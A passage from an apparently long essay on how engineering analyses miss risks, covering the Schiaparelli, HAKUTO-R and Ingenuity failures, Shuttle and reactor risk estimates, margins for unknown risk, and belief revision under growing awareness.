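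The software compared the radar's measurements with the motion it had calculated from the gyroscopes and accelerometers, and the two disagreed for more than five seconds. The designers had considered only one cause for such a disagreement, a faulty radar. But they also knew that Schiaparelli could not land without the radar, so they had programmed the software to start using it anyway after five seconds. The software then multiplied correct distances by the cosine of the wrong angle.

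The calculated altitude, being negative, was below the height set for releasing the parachute, so Schiaparelli released it. The thrusters then started, and were set to stop once the sum of the lander's kinetic and potential energy fell below a threshold. At an altitude of −3,600 metres in Martian gravity, each kilogram has a potential energy of about −13,000 joules. Even at 100 metres per second, its kinetic energy is only 5,000 joules, so the sum was far below the threshold from the start. The thrusters shut down after 3 seconds, the shortest firing the control logic allowed. ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed* (2017) gives the planned firing time as 30 seconds. Schiaparelli was still 3.7 kilometres up, and it fell for about 34 seconds while its computer switched on the systems meant for use on the ground.

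### What Schiaparelli's simulator lacked

The engineers had verified the whole descent with a single simulator and a Monte Carlo campaign. The simulator modeled the air, the radar, the thrusters and the parachute, but its parachute model left out area oscillations. At supersonic speeds, a canopy repeatedly collapses partway and refills, so its pull on the lander rises and falls. The inquiry concluded that this effect could explain the fast rotation on its own.

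The simulation lacked a mechanism, as it did with the dust in the invented moon probe example. Ten million runs would have sampled the wind and the air density more finely, but the canopy would not have collapsed in any of them.

Some of the simulation runs before the flight had hinted at the problem, with turning rates above 150 degrees per second. Tolker-Nielsen reports that the engineers left too little margin above that figure, and that nobody pushed the most influential values in the run in question to their worst. The engineers expected rates safely below the sensor's limit, so they didn't guard against saturation. Studying that one run for a few hours might have been more useful than doing thousands more.

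A better parachute model might still not have saved Schiaparelli, because the engineers also had the wrong duration for the saturation flag. The lead contractor, not the sensor's supplier, had written the simulator's model of the sensor unit. Nobody measured the flag's duration when the unit was delivered or tested a saturated unit afterwards. The inquiry judged that the landing would probably have succeeded if the flag had lasted 15 milliseconds, as the engineers assumed. A simulator with a perfect parachute model and that assumed duration would therefore probably have shown a safe landing, so engineers had to correct both models to reproduce the crash.

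Physical tests would not easily have filled the gap either. Engineers could not feed motion into the sensor unit on the test bench, so they checked only the wiring and the direction of the unit's signals there. The project had cancelled a high-altitude drop test of the parachute, but that test would have been subsonic and could not have revealed the supersonic behaviour.

NASA had published a model of the missing effect in 2013. *Parachute Models Used in the Mars Science Laboratory*, by Cruz, Way and colleagues, describes the simulation for the Curiosity rover's landing. Each run multiplies the parachute's forces by a factor that swings irregularly around 1 and settles at 1 as the speed drops to 1.4 times that of sound. The engineers adjusted the factor until it resembled data from a parachute test for the Viking missions and from the Phoenix landing on Mars. It doesn't represent the airflow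 that causes the oscillation, which the paper calls "poorly understood".

After the crash, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) simulated Schiaparelli's parachute with its own detailed model, and a substantial number of runs exceeded the sensor's limit. A Monte Carlo campaign could therefore have found the problem if it had used a different parachute model. The inquiry concluded that rates high enough to saturate the sensor "were to be expected". For the next mission, it recommended a cruder test, which applies an oscillating force to the simulated lander and varies the force's strength and direction to see what the software can withstand. This test doesn't require a theory of parachutes, so it is a good way to probe a design when the physics is in doubt.

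### HAKUTO-R and the crater rim

HAKUTO-R Mission 1, a commercial lander from the Tokyo company ispace, began its descent from about 100 kilometres above the Moon on 26 April 2023, Japanese time. It estimated its altitude from inertial sensors, which track the lander's own motion, and corrected the estimate with a laser rangefinder pointed at the ground. According to SpaceNews's report on the company's briefing, the two altitude readings had converged by the time the lander approached its target inside Atlas Crater.

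Then it crossed the crater's rim, and the ground beneath it dropped by about three kilometres. The rangefinder measured the change correctly. According to ispace (2023), the difference between the measured and estimated altitudes exceeded the software's limit, so the software classified the reading as a sensor fault and ignored the rangefinder from then on.

Suppose the estimate is 6 kilometres when the reading jumps from 6 to 9. The software rejects the 9 and continues from 6. A little later the estimate is 5 and the rangefinder returns 8, so the difference is still 3 kilometres. Only the rejected readings could have corrected the estimate, so a rule that compares each reading with the estimate will keep rejecting them.

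The lander carried out the rest of its descent as planned, but too high. It was upright and had slowed to less than 1 metre per second, but its estimated altitude was zero when it was still about five kilometres above the ground. At that speed the remaining distance would have taken more than 80 minutes, and the fuel ran out before then. A fall of five kilometres in lunar gravity ends at about 127 metres per second, which agrees with the company's figure of more than 100.

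The rim accounts for about three of the five kilometres. ispace's statement doesn't explain the other two, but they may have come from the inertial estimate, which drifts when nothing corrects it.

The company had run many landing simulations, but it changed its destination after the critical design review in February 2021, when engineers approved the detailed design. The original site was in Lacus Somniorum, a plain of volcanic rock with few craters. Chief technology officer Ryo Ujiie said the company moved the landing to Atlas to get more benefit from the mission for itself and its customers. Mehta's *Moon Monday #129* puts the final choice one month before the December 2022 launch, while *Private Japanese moon lander crashed after being confused by a crater* puts the change several months before. Either way, the simulations did not adequately represent the terrain along the new route.

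More runs over the plain would not have helped, since the plain has no three-kilometre cliff. The simulator already had the mechanisms and data it needed, and Mehta reports that it used real maps of the lunar surface. A single run along the actual route would quite likely have shown the rangefinder's reading jump and the software reject it. Of the three accidents, this was by far the easiest to prevent by simulation. ispace accepted the blame, including for the requirements it had given Draper, the American firm that supplied the landing software. Quartz reported that ispace planned more specific terrain simulations and an earlier decision on the landing site for its next mission.

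### Ingenuity over smooth sand

NASA sent Ingenuity, a helicopter weighing less than two kilograms, to find out whether powered flight on Mars was possible. NASA planned up to five flights within 30 days, over a site engineers had chosen for its flat ground, but Ingenuity made 72 over nearly three years.

Ingenuity's navigation method suited the original plan. *The Ingenuity Mars Helicopter Specified and Analyzed* (2025) describes it as dead reckoning with corrections. Inertial sensors tracked the helicopter's motion, but small errors built up. To correct them, a camera photographed the ground 30 times a second, and software followed visible features, such as pebbles, from one image to the next. An altimeter measured height. The method needs features to follow, and the original software also assumed that they all lay on flat ground.

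The team knew about the second limit and managed it well for a long time. In July 2021, flight 9 crossed an eroded crater and sloping terrain. NASA's *Flight 9 Was a Nail-Biter, but Ingenuity Came Through With Flying Colors* explains that slopes make features cross the camera's view at different speeds, which the software misread as a change in the helicopter's heading. The team simulated the flight in advance, slowed the helicopter where it dipped into the crater, and set aside a landing area with a radius of 50 metres. Ingenuity landed about 47 metres from the centre, only about 3 metres inside the edge. Simulation worked here because the engineers knew which weakness to simulate. *Mars helicopter Ingenuity aces 1st flight after major software update* reports that an update in late 2022 dealt with slopes by adding elevation maps. Those maps don't help over smooth sand, where the camera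 has too few features to track.

By the end of 2023 Ingenuity had reached a region of sand ripples. On flight 70, on 22 December, it crossed the widest stretch of nearly featureless ground it had flown over, according to NASA's *Ingenuity’s View of Sand Ripples During Flight 70*. That caption also mentions a rough landing, but according to the engineers' later account, reported by SpaceNews, the serious trouble came on the next flight. The navigation was "starting to struggle" on flight 70, though within the limits of past experience. On flight 71 it triggered an emergency landing, and the helicopter touched down moving sideways at about 2.5 metres per second, five times the speed its designers had allowed for.

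Flight 72, on 18 January 2024, was a short vertical hop to check the Ingenuity helicopter and find its position. The helicopter climbed to 12 metres and started down after 19 seconds. At around 20 seconds the software could no longer find enough surface features to follow, and by 32 seconds the helicopter was on the ground with its blades broken. According to JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024), Ingenuity most likely landed with too much sideways speed on the slope of a ripple, then pitched and rolled, which bent the spinning blades until they snapped.

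Twelve seconds is a long time to fly on inertial sensors alone. The limit on sideways speed was about 0.5 metres per second, and an error of 0.04 metres per second squared in the estimated acceleration produces a speed error of about that size in 12 seconds. In Martian gravity, misjudging the helicopter's tilt by about two thirds of a degree is enough to cause that acceleration error. Flight 71 had the same difficulty. The helicopter made an emergency landing because it had lost its good estimate of speed, which it needed to land gently.

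There is less evidence for the helicopter than for the landers. Håvard Grip, Ingenuity's first pilot, said several scenarios fitted the data, and the engineers could not rule out that fatigue or unseen damage from flight 71 had broken the blades just before touchdown.

More simulations before launch would have helped little, since they would have tested a five-flight mission over pebbly ground. The team could later have simulated smooth sand to learn how bad the navigation would become, but once Ingenuity had landed among the ripples, it had to take off from there. The decision that mattered was to fly into the region, which was reasonable because the helicopter had long since finished its original task and keeping it safely on the ground would have ended its usefulness as a scout.

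### Safeguards that protected the wrong estimate

Ingenuity did not have enough data. The two landers had correct data about the ground but used it incorrectly, and a safeguard was involved in both cases.

On HAKUTO-R, the safeguard was the filter that rejected the rangefinder. Ujiie said the company had included it to make the lander "more robust against a sensor hardware failure". On Schiaparelli, the safeguard was the comparison between the radar and the inertial sensors, and the rule for handling disagreements between them. HAKUTO-R discarded the distance measurement, while Schiaparelli kept it. But both programs treated a disagreement as evidence against the ground-sensing instrument, and neither checked the internal estimate.

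The rule was reasonable for HAKUTO-R's first destination. Suppose, using invented figures, that the rangefinder has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a false jump of three kilometres during a descent, and that the chance of flying over a real drop of that size on the plain is 1 in a million. If a jump appears, the odds are 1,000 to 1 that the sensor is at fault, so ignoring it is correct. After the landing site was moved to Atlas, the lander was certain to cross the rim, so the same jump was almost certainly real and the unchanged filter would nearly always be wrong to ignore it.

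Removing the safeguards would have exposed the landers to the faults they were meant to protect against. Without the filter, HAKUTO-R might have survived the crater, but a broken rangefinder could then have given it a false height. If Schiaparelli had stopped using the radar when sensor readings conflicted, it would have had no way to land.

The Schiaparelli inquiry also proposed checking the lander's internal estimate. Altitude can't be negative, and it can't change from 3.7 kilometres to a value below ground in one second. The estimated attitude was impossible too, because a lander pointing its radar at the sky would not receive echoes from the surface of Mars. None of these checks is specific to the parachute, so they would catch a bad estimate whatever its cause, including causes that no engineer had thought of. There was a similar contradiction on HAKUTO-R, whose estimated altitude had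 reached zero while it was still descending.

Detecting the contradiction would not have been enough to land Schiaparelli, because it had no procedure for continuing with a damaged estimate. Tolker-Nielsen reports that the inquiry believed a landing was still possible with the equipment on board, because the radar could have helped to re-establish which way was down. That is plausible, but nobody has demonstrated it in flight, and designers would have had to write and test an extra landing mode for a failure they did not expect. It is generally harder for a machine to tell a broken sensor from a real surprise than these checks suggest, because most surprises don't produce an estimate as obviously impossible as a spacecraft below the ground.

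### Whether the accidents were foreseeable

A critic could object that everything in these accidents was foreseeable. NASA had published a model of parachute oscillation three years before Schiaparelli flew. Maps showed the rim of Atlas Crater. NASA had also written about the limits of Ingenuity's navigation in 2021. On this view, the knowledge existed but didn't reach the people building the models, so the remedy is better review and communication, and machines that can handle the unknown aren't needed.

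The objection is right about HAKUTO-R. The company had the map, the simulator and the route, but did not test them together thoroughly enough after the landing site changed. The objection is wrong about Ingenuity, because the team had the relevant knowledge and deliberately flew the helicopter beyond its design limits.

The Schiaparelli inquiry largely supports the critic. It found that the engineers should have identified the risk, and it recommended that ESA ask NASA to review the parachute model for the next mission. It also described pressures that make such oversights likely. The project gave up backup electronics partway through development because it was short of money, and the need to meet a launch window that comes every 26 months "opened the door for undue shortcuts" in fault protection.

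Yet the inquiry knew from the crash which model to examine, while the engineers had to work without that hindsight. Their simulator had about a dozen main components, each with its own specialist literature, and an error in any of them could have spoiled the result. They also could not have copied NASA's model directly, since Cruz and colleagues warn that other missions should examine its numbers critically before using them. Engineers at NASA knew about the oscillation, but it was still an unmodelled risk for Schiaparelli because the mission's analysis did not represent it, and their knowledge could not help the lander's software 3.7 kilometres above Mars.

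A project can use both remedies. Better review would have put the oscillation into the simulator, and a check for negative altitude might have helped even if the review had missed it. A project that relies on review alone has to find all the relevant knowledge before launch.

Accident reports also bias judgments of foreseeability, because investigators can name only causes that somebody understands. Nearly every explained accident will therefore look foreseeable to someone. InSight's unexpectedly high deceleration stayed unexplained, and because the lander survived, no inquiry pursued the matter as ESA's did after Schiaparelli crashed. Jan Woerner, then ESA's director general, said that if Schiaparelli's sensor had not saturated and the landing had succeeded, ESA would probably not have found the other weak spots, and its engineers would have carried them into the next mission.

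## Low-probability risks that were assessed, and risks that were never modelled

Schiaparelli's engineers modelled how the lander would move under its parachute, but they allowed too little for uncertainty and expected it to turn much more slowly than it did. Engineers can also leave a danger out of an analysis altogether, which is harder for a reviewer to notice than a figure that is far too low. They make both mistakes when estimating the chance of an accident, and the histories of rockets, the Space Shuttle and nuclear reactors give a rough idea of how much such estimates leave out.

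### Risk as a list of scenarios

Analysts usually estimate low-probability risks with probabilistic risk assessment. They list the events that could start an accident, trace how each might spread through the system, and combine the failure rates of parts and people into an overall probability of an accident. The American Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first full assessment of this kind, and NASA later adopted the method for crewed spacecraft.

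Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, define risk as the answer to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what would the consequences be? Each answer is a triplet of a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and its consequence *x*, and the risk is the whole set:

R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, for i = 1 to N

They reject the common shorthand "probability times consequence", since it can give a rare disaster the same score as a frequent nuisance. For the invented moon probe, the set might look like this:

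| Scenario | Probability | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Tips over on a steep slope | 0.5% | Probe lost |
| Drifts into a boulder in a gust | 0.3% | Probe lost |
| Thruster fails | 0.2% | Probe lost |
| Antenna bends at touchdown | 2% | Half the data lost |

If the scenarios don't overlap, the chance of losing the probe is the sum of the first three lines, or 1%. The dust cloud has no line, so it adds nothing to the total. Although no engineer would defend a probability of zero for an unstudied scenario, leaving it out has the same effect on the sum.

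Kaplan and Garrick illustrate the problem with a man in Los Angeles in whose mailbox someone had put a rattlesnake. He would have said that reaching into the mailbox carried no risk. That answer was reasonable given what he knew, and a calculated risk also depends on what the analyst knows. Kaplan (1997) later added a small "c" after the brackets in the formula to stress that the set ought to be complete.

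Critics of the Reactor Safety Study argued that the list of possible scenarios is infinite, so any finite analysis leaves some out, and that the omitted scenarios were the ones to worry about. Kaplan and Garrick accept this but reject the conclusion that nobody should build reactors, because every alternative has unlisted scenarios too. Their reply is fair, but the alternatives may not have them to the same extent, since people have had more time to discover unexpected problems with a familiar kind of power station than with a new one.

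They also propose adding a line N + 1, called "other", to cover everything the list omits. This makes the list complete by definition, and the question becomes what probability to assign to that line.

### Challenger and Columbia

An assessed risk is one that the analysts have listed with a well-founded probability, such as the probe's steep slope. An underappreciated risk is one that the engineers know about but whose probability or consequences they greatly underestimate. An unmodelled risk is missing from the analysis. Dust would be underappreciated if the probe's engineers had considered it and dismissed it after one poor experiment, and unmodelled if they had never included it.

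The two Shuttle accidents show how hard it can be to apply these labels. Challenger broke up during launch in January 1986, after hot gas leaked past a rubber O-ring seal in a booster and reached the external fuel tank. Columbia broke up on its return in February 2003, after hot gas entered its wing through a hole that a piece of insulating foam had punched in the leading edge during launch.

*The Role of NASA Safety Thresholds and Goals in Achieving Adequate Safety* (Dezfuli, Everett and colleagues, 2014) classes the risks behind the Challenger and Columbia accidents as underappreciated. It uses the term only for risks that engineers underestimate because they don't understand how the accident comes about, and excludes risks that nobody has analysed in detail. A companion paper written for NASA, *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*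 (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett), gives the reasons for this label. It reports that engineers knew before the accidents that O-rings could fail in the cold and that foam could damage the orbiter, but earlier successes had made them overconfident, and they had not checked their model of foam damage over the full range of flight conditions.

In *Risk Acceptance Personality Paradigm*, Massie and Morris instead treat Columbia as a case of "unknown unknowns", things that people don't know they don't know. Engineers had calculated the wing's strength against the worst loads they expected, but the foam hit it harder than their models could represent. Tests after the accident showed that the wing's panels were tougher than the specification required, but that foam could still make a 16-by-17-inch hole.

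The disagreement is partly about how specifically to describe the scenario. Engineers were familiar with foam striking the orbiter, but had not thought it credible that foam could make a hole in the leading edge. A scenario that analysts dismiss as not credible adds as little to the calculated risk as one they never thought of, so no one can tell from that figure which mistake they made.

The flight records support the label "underappreciated". *Quantitative Risk Analysis Support to Decision-Making for New Systems* (Youngblood and Dezfuli, 2019) points out that the mechanisms behind both losses had already appeared as anomalies on earlier flights, but NASA's procedures failed to bring out what they meant. A team can look for underappreciated risks in its own records, but it is less likely to find unmodelled ones there, especially before a first flight.

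### The Shuttle's risk in hindsight

Estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle crew on one flight varied enormously over the life of the program. Benjamin and colleagues collected them:

| Date | Estimated risk per flight | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | Engineering judgement |
| 1983 | About 1 in 35 | Similar approach with more use of data |
| 1995 | 1 in 131 | NASA's first in-house assessment, limited in scope |
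| 1998 | 1 in 234 | Similar to 1995, but treating the vehicle's elements separately |
| 2003–2010 | 1 in 61 to 1 in 90 | Full assessments after Columbia |

*Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) applied NASA's latest risk model, which incorporated 30 years of flight experience, to the Shuttle as it had been at earlier dates, to find out what the risk had really been. It estimated the risk for the first flight, in 1981, at about 1 in 12.

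Benjamin and colleagues then estimated the risk a careful analyst could have calculated at the time. They took the hindsight figures and reduced two entries, booster failure and debris strikes during launch, to the much lower values in the latest model. The difference between the two totals represents the risk that only the accidents revealed. The hindsight risk was about 5 times what a detailed analysis would have predicted just before flight 25, Challenger's last, and about 3 times before flight 87.

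The factor of 5 depends on a hypothetical analysis, since nobody did a full assessment before 1986. It assumes that an analyst in 1985 would have rated the boosters and the foam about as safe as they became after NASA redesigned them. An analyst who took the cold-weather evidence seriously would have come closer to the truth. The 1983 estimate of 1 in 35 was too low by a factor of only about 3.

The flight record cannot confirm the factor of five either. If the risk was 1 in 12 on every flight, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row was about 12%. If the risk was 1 in 60, the chance of at least one loss in 25 flights was about 34%. The record of 24 safe flights and one loss is compatible with either figure. The evidence for the higher figure comes from what engineers later learned about seals and foam.

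Hamlin found that the risk barely fell over the first 25 flights and then changed in steps. The redesign after Challenger cut it by about 40%. NASA later stopped using Freon to apply the tank's foam, in order to comply with a government directive. More debris then began to hit the orbiter, and the risk rose by about 80%. The changes after Columbia reduced it by about 35%. Nobody intended the Freon change to affect the Shuttle's safety, but a modification made for one purpose can introduce a new way of failing. The number of undiscovered failure modes therefore doesn't simply fall as a system gains experience.

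### First launches and reactor accidents

Benjamin and colleagues also examined 19 launcher families that first flew between 1957 and 1998. Fifteen of them had flown at least five times by the end of 1999, and 21 of the 75 launches that made up their first five flights failed (28%). Across all 19 families, 251 of 3,665 launches failed (about 7%). New launchers therefore failed about four times as often as launchers in general.

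The factor of four depends on how the failure rates are averaged. The early figure counts each rocket family equally, but Soyuz and its sister Molniya account for 43% of the launches used to calculate the overall rate of 7%. If every family with five launches counts equally in both figures, the overall failure rate is about 12% and early launches were only a little over twice as risky. Two families that had flown twelve times or fewer raise that average, and without them the ratio is about three. New rockets are clearly riskier than established ones, but the data don't show precisely how much riskier.

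Early failures may come from risks that engineers expected rather than from unmodelled ones. For example, engineers may expect a new engine to be unreliable and improve it later. Most of these launchers never had a probabilistic assessment, so Benjamin and colleagues used the fall in failure rates over time to separate expected from unexpected risk. They estimated a rocket's starting failure rate from its first ten failures, which for Atlas occurred within its first 19 flights.

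They concluded that the total initial risk was about ten times the known risk for Molniya and Soyuz, which Soviet engineers developed in extreme haste, and about three times the known risk for Atlas. For Delta, the two were roughly equal. Delta's designers had started from an older rocket, Thor, which failed in five of its first ten launches, and had replaced the parts that proved unreliable. Thor's failures had already revealed most of the problems that would otherwise have surprised them.

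Reactors allow a more direct comparison because a prediction existed beforehand. The Reactor Safety Study put the chance of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. By the end of 2012, the world's commercial reactors had operated for 15,080 reactor-years and had three such accidents: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. That is about 1 in 5,000 per reactor-year, four times the predicted rate, if the Fukushima meltdowns count as one accident because a single event caused them.

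Three accidents are a small sample. If the predicted rate had been correct, the chance of three or more in that time would have been about 4%, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation but cannot be ruled out. The prediction was also for American reactors, and Chernobyl was a Soviet design.

The causes of these accidents are more informative than their number. At Three Mile Island, operators could not diagnose the problem because the control room instruments were poor, a factor the study had not included. At Chernobyl, operators took actions of a kind that risk analyses did not cover at the time. Benjamin and colleagues class only Fukushima as a known risk. Counting Fukushima alone gives one accident in 15,080 reactor-years, which is close to the predicted rate. This suggests that the analysts assessed the scenarios they had listed well but failed to list others that led to accidents.

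Garrick (2018), in *The Challenges (and Opportunities) Facing the Risk Sciences*, calls incompleteness the most prominent criticism of quantitative risk analysis. But he adds that analysts know how to make fuller assessments and often don't, because regulations don't require them. The gap between calculated and actual risk therefore includes risks that analysts could have assessed, as well as those that nobody could have foreseen.

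### A margin for the missing risk

Spacecraft projects routinely keep margins for cost and mass, which tend to grow, but they have not usually kept one for risk. NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel called for a risk margin in its 2014 report, warning that the actual risk of the Space Launch System rocket and the Orion capsule could be significantly higher than the calculated risk, especially on early flights.

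Benjamin and colleagues suggest how large that reserve should be. Their margin ratio is the risk from unknown and underappreciated causes divided by the known risk:

| Margin ratio | Kind of system | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At least 125 flights of the same or an equivalent system, and risk has levelled off | Shuttle, Atlas, Delta and Soyuz after 125 flights |
| About 1 | Familiar technology, little time pressure, safety ahead of cost and schedule | Delta's first 75 flights |
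| About 2 | New technology and time pressure, but safety ahead of cost and schedule | Shuttle's first 75 flights, had the post-Columbia improvements been in place |
| About 4 | New technology and time pressure, with cost or schedule at least equal to safety | Shuttle's first 75 flights |
| Up to 9 | Extreme time pressure and designs well beyond existing knowledge | Molniya and Soyuz's first 75 flights |

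Suppose an agency will tolerate a 1% chance of losing a crew on a new spacecraft, and the ratio of other risk to calculated risk is 4. Calculated risk can then make up only a fifth of the total, so it must stay below 0.2%, or 1 in 500. A design with a calculated risk of 0.8% would fail the requirement even though that figure is below 1%.

The margin can shrink with experience. For the launchers and the Shuttle, Benjamin and colleagues fitted a curve in which total early risk falls in proportion to e^(−0.018n) after *n* flights, so it halves about every 40 flights and is down to roughly a tenth after 125. They attribute the similar pace across programs to a shared policy of removing each cause of failure once it appeared. The Shuttle's uneven history shows that the curve describes a long-run trend and doesn't predict the change from one flight to the next.

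When analysts set the margin by multiplying the known risk by a fixed ratio, those who leave out more scenarios calculate a lower known risk and so need a smaller margin. Benjamin and colleagues guard against this by requiring a full assessment whose result is in line with those for comparable systems. They defend the ratio by arguing that measures against known accidents often protect against unknown ones too. For instance, the better control-room displays that followed Three Mile Island would help operators in many emergencies. Benjamin and colleagues concede that the argument fails when a measure guards only against one specific event.

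### A formula for unknown risk

Everett and Dezfuli (2018), in *A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, start from the total instead. Let P_K be the probability of failure from known causes, P_U the probability from unknown causes, and P_T the probability from any cause. If known and unknown causes are independent, then

P_T = P_K + P_U − P_K × P_U

The last term avoids counting twice the missions in which both kinds of cause would have struck. Solving for the unknown part gives

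P_U = (P_T − P_K) / (1 − P_K)

If the known risk is 0.1 and the total risk is 0.3, the unknown risk is 0.2 / 0.9, or about 0.22. A mission then has a 0.9 chance of avoiding failure from known causes and a 0.78 chance of avoiding failure from unknown ones. Multiplying these gives about 0.7, which matches the chance of success for a total risk of 0.3.

An ordinary risk assessment gives P_K but not P_T, which Everett and Dezfuli take from experts' beliefs about systems of the same type. They note that launch vehicles have never done much better than one failure in 200 launches. So an engineer could reasonably doubt that a new vehicle will fail less often than once in 500 launches, whatever its own risk assessment shows.

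Since neither input is known exactly, they also ran the calculation with a spread of values around 0.1 and 0.3, which gave an average unknown risk of 0.23. That version assumes the two risks are high or low together, as they would be if poor safety management made both worse. They add a step in which experts see the known risk, then use an estimate of how complete the analysis is to revise their belief about the total risk.

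When somebody finds a new scenario, the subtraction lowers the estimate of unknown risk if the total is held fixed, while a fixed margin ratio raises it. Suppose the discovery raises the known risk from 0.1 to 0.15. If the total stays at 0.3, the subtraction formula lowers the unknown risk from 0.22 to 0.18, whereas a margin ratio of 2 raises it from 0.2 to 0.3. Either result can be sensible, because the discovery may mean that one fewer surprise remains, or it may be a sign that the analysts were careless and many more remain. Analysts who choose one of these methods are assuming one of these explanations before they have looked at the evidence.

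### Whether an unmodelled risk can have a number

Kaplan and Garrick argue that analysts can assign a probability to the "other" line, as they do to any other scenario. To do so, analysts apply Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of evidence. They always have at least one piece of evidence, which is that no scenario in the "other" category has occurred yet, since they would have given it its own line if it had.

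Once an unmodelled risk causes an accident, it joins the list of known risks. The unmodelled category therefore contains no past accidents, whether the last decade brought constant surprises or none, and that zero is not evidence that such risks are rare. To estimate how common they are, an analyst has to count the past accidents that were missing from the list when they happened, much as the Good-Turing estimate counts new kinds of event. Benjamin and colleagues do roughly this when they separate Three Mile Island and Chernobyl from Fukushima. Such a count gives evidence about the size of the "other" line, though it doesn't show which risks belong there.

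The answer then depends on which history the analyst chooses. Suppose the moon probe has a calculated risk of 1%. If its engineers compare it with first landings by new teams, and 30% of those failed, the formula gives an unknown risk of about 29%. If they compare it with all landings by experienced agencies, and 10% failed, the answer is about 9%. (Both failure rates are invented.) The known risk hardly affects either result, so the estimate depends mostly on which group the probe more closely resembles, and the formula can't determine that. If the chosen failure rate is lower than the known risk, the formula gives a negative probability, which shows that the engineers' assumptions conflict.

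Hindsight also affects the figures. Hamlin acknowledges that after 30 years it is easy to point to risks that are now obvious. Analysts can add the O-rings and the foam to the Shuttle's early risk because accidents exposed them. The hindsight total may be too low, because it still omits any serious weakness that never caused an accident. But a cause that has destroyed a vehicle may look more probable in retrospect than it was, which would make the total too high.

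A mission that flies once, such as a probe with one attempt at landing, faces the risk at the start of the curve and does not benefit from the halving of risk over 40 flights. Launcher programs improved by learning from lost rockets, and 13 of the 15 families failed at least once in their first five launches. Their owners could accept these losses because most of the rockets carried no people and more rockets followed. Youngblood and Dezfuli add that such risk curves only weakly predict the risk on a first flight. They recommend learning from anomalies that fall short of accidents, which works only if such anomalies occur before the first serious failure.

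These objections rule out a precise estimate, but they don't justify treating unmodelled risk as zero. An engineer's estimate that a new lander's unmodelled risk is probably between 5% and 40% is useful, particularly if the official figure for the whole mission is 1%. Reporting it as 22% would be wrong, because that implies more precision than the estimate has.

### Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty

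The economist Frank Knight argued in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921) that some chances can't be measured. He used "risk" for situations where people can work out a probability, either by calculation, as with dice, or from a long record of similar cases. A champagne maker can't tell which bottles will burst, but knows from experience roughly what share will, and can treat the loss as an ordinary cost. Knight used "uncertainty" for situations too unusual to belong to any such group of cases. People still have to make a judgement about them, but have no record to check it against.

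By this standard, the wear of a thruster that has flown a thousand times is a risk, and the hardness of the ground on an unvisited moon is an uncertainty. Engineers can list that uncertainty in the table, even if they have to guess its probability. An unmodelled danger is not in the table at all, so it doesn't get even a guessed probability.

Kaplan and Garrick would say that probability applies to all of these. For them a probability measures how confident someone is, so even an event that can happen only once has one, and they hold that people with too little data have nothing else to use. Youngblood and Dezfuli take a position in between. They argue that analysts often can't justify any single set of starting probabilities, and that the choice still affects the answer when data are sparse. As an alternative, they describe repeating the calculation with every reasonable set. If all the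 results favour the same decision, the choice of set doesn't matter; otherwise, the analyst can report only a range.

The most defensible way to use estimates of unmodelled risk is to check whether the decision changes across their range. If a lander needs a backup altimeter whether its unmodelled risk is 5% or 40%, a more precise estimate isn't needed. If the backup justifies its added weight only when the risk is above 20%, the decision-makers should know that there isn't enough evidence to determine whether to include it.

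### Revising beliefs after discovering a new possibility

Sooner or later someone thinks of the dust. Bayes' theorem doesn't cover this moment, because it moves probability among possibilities that are already on the list. Decision theorists call the discovery of a new possibility growing awareness, and Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, proposed a rule for it. When a new possibility appears, the old ones should keep their relative odds:

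P_new(A) / P_new(B) = P_old(A) / P_old(B)

Suppose the probe's altimeter reading suddenly drops during a test flight on Earth. The engineers give a probability of 0.75 to a broken sensor and 0.25 to a real rise in the ground, so the odds are three to one. Then one of them realises that dust could have reflected the laser, and they give dust a probability of 0.2. They must divide the remaining 0.8 three to one, giving 0.6 to the broken sensor and 0.2 to the rise in the ground.

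The rule doesn't supply the 0.2 for dust. *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence* (Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum, 2021) observes that the rule leaves the new set of probabilities partly undetermined. The rule also does little to restrict what people should then do. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Chambers and Hayashi, 2018) proves that when new consequences appear, the theory allows any reversal of preference among the available actions.

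A discovery can also eliminate an old possibility. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, describe an injured athlete who thinks a painkiller has an even chance of letting him compete next month. He then learns that the drug is highly addictive. Taking it would require rehabilitation, which rules out competing next month, and might end his career. Their revised rule preserves the odds only among the old possibilities that remain.

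Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, doubt that rationality requires even this. They grant that the rule is appealing in simple cases. Suppose someone thinks tonight's foreign film is twice as likely to be German as French, and then realises that it could be a drama, not only a thriller or a comedy. They have no obvious reason to change the two-to-one odds. But a new idea can change how a person understands the old possibilities and the relations between them. There is then no clear line between the beliefs it affects and those it doesn't, so a general instruction to keep the unaffected ones fixed has no definite meaning.

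The altimeter example shows how this could happen. The engineers may have favoured a broken sensor because the same model had given strange readings on three earlier flights. If all three flights were over dusty ground, dust explains those readings too. The engineers then lose their reason for favouring a broken sensor, but the evidence for a real rise in the ground is unchanged, so the three-to-one odds should change. One could reply that the engineers have learned something about the earlier flights as well as thinking of a new possibility, so they should apply the rule first and then make an ordinary Bayesian update. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, also separates the process into two stages, and argues that theorists must explain how the set of possibilities changes before they can say how to spread probability over it. It is safer for engineers to recheck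 the old evidence whenever they discover a new mechanism than just to scale down the old probabilities.

Steele and Stefánsson argue in *Beyond Uncertainty* that people can predict they will become aware of new possibilities without being able to predict which ones. Their opening example is a conservationist deciding whether to release a moth to eat an invasive cactus. She considers that the moth may ignore the cactus, but not that it may become a pest itself. She could still notice that released animals have caused unexpected trouble before, and be more cautious as a result.

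### What to do about each kind of risk

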